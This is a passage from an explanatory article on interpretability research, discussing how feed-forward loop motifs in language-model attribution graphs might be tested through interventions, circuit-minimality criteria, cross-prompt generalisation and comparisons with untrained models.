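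Some properties of feed-forward loops do not depend on timing and could carry over to attribution graphs. Opposing paths can still cancel, and the output of an incoherent loop can still peak at an intermediate input. In Kenney's graph for the Dallas question, one loop between features related to capitals has a negative direct edge and a positive indirect path. Whether X raises or lowers Z overall depends on which path is stronger, so we can't conclude from the signs alone that the loop suppresses a wrong answer.

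A model could also respond to how long something lasts in the text, rather than within one run. Attention can combine information from many positions, so a feature might activate only after several words on the same topic. Researchers could test this by comparing prompts that mention the topic once with prompts that mention it repeatedly. They would then have to cut the loop's indirect path to find out whether the loop was responsible.

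### Testing what a loop does

If Y and Z fall when X is inhibited, that is only weak evidence for a feed-forward loop in an attribution graph. Ameisen and colleagues explain that when the attention patterns are fixed, an experiment is almost certain to confirm the direct edges between features, because it uses the same linear weights that produced those edges. The knock-on effects are more informative. In a feed-forward loop, X has direct edges to both Y and Z, so both can respond almost automatically even if the path from Y to Z does not matter.

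A better experiment would remove X's direct contribution to Z while holding Y at its original value, then remove Y's contribution while leaving the direct edge intact, and finally remove both. In the example with contributions of 3 and 4, removing either one turns Z off if the threshold is 5. If the threshold is 2, Z turns off only when both are removed. This would reveal the gate that the graph omits, provided the experimenter also checks the model's output. Lindsey and colleagues regard effects on the output as the most important validation of their graphs.

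The indirect path deserves this extra attention because the transcoder is least reliable over several steps. When Ameisen and colleagues perturbed the original model and its substitute in the same way, the effects had a similarity of about 0.8 one layer later, but they differed considerably more after further layers. In another test on 20 prompts, the influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of removing the first feature. The graphs are therefore useful for choosing experiments, but an indirect path in a graph may not exist in the model. The group also usually tried each intervention at several layers and used the one with the largest effect, so it is easier to confirm the general direction of an effect than its predicted size.

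*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024) applies broader requirements, testing whether a proposed circuit preserves the model's behaviour, whether the behaviour is localised in the circuit, and whether the circuit is minimal, with no unnecessary parts. Of the six published circuits it examines, those that researchers built into a model by hand met these criteria, while those discovered in trained models met them to varying degrees.

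Requiring a circuit to be minimal is a particular problem for feed-forward loops. If either the direct edge or the chain through Y is enough to keep Z active, each preserves the behaviour on its own, so each is a minimal circuit without a feed-forward loop. Which one a researcher finds may depend on which edge the search removes first. If the exact strength of Z matters, neither may be sufficient, so the result also depends on how closely the circuit has to reproduce the model. Ameisen and colleagues cite earlier work that found that scores for whether a circuit preserves behaviour are highly sensitive to seemingly minor changes in how researchers remove components.

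A loop's role on one prompt also need not extend to others. The graph for the Oakland prompt looks much like the one for Dallas, with California in place of Texas, but only after the researchers have grouped the features. When Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku twelve prompts that it completed with "during", no feature was active on all twelve. A loop of individual features can therefore disappear on another prompt even if the model is doing much the same thing. To claim that a loop has a general role, researchers would have to define the groups in advance, test many prompts, and check that cutting the loop affects the predicted behaviour more than it affects unrelated behaviours.

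None of these interventions would show that training favoured the loop. A useful control would be to compare attribution graphs from trained and untrained models with the same architecture, using the same kind of transcoder and the same number of nodes and edges. If the untrained model had as many loops, the architecture and the method would be enough to explain them.

Motif counts can be useful without any claim about function. Kenney suggests using them to flag unusual graphs for closer inspection, and the ratio of loops to open patterns could also help predict when a model will answer incorrectly, alongside other measurements. To be useful for prediction, the counts would need to predict errors on new prompts better than simpler measurements do. The number of edges would be a good first comparison, since it had a rank correlation of 0.86 with the raw Z-score of the feed-forward loop in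 Kenney's graphs.
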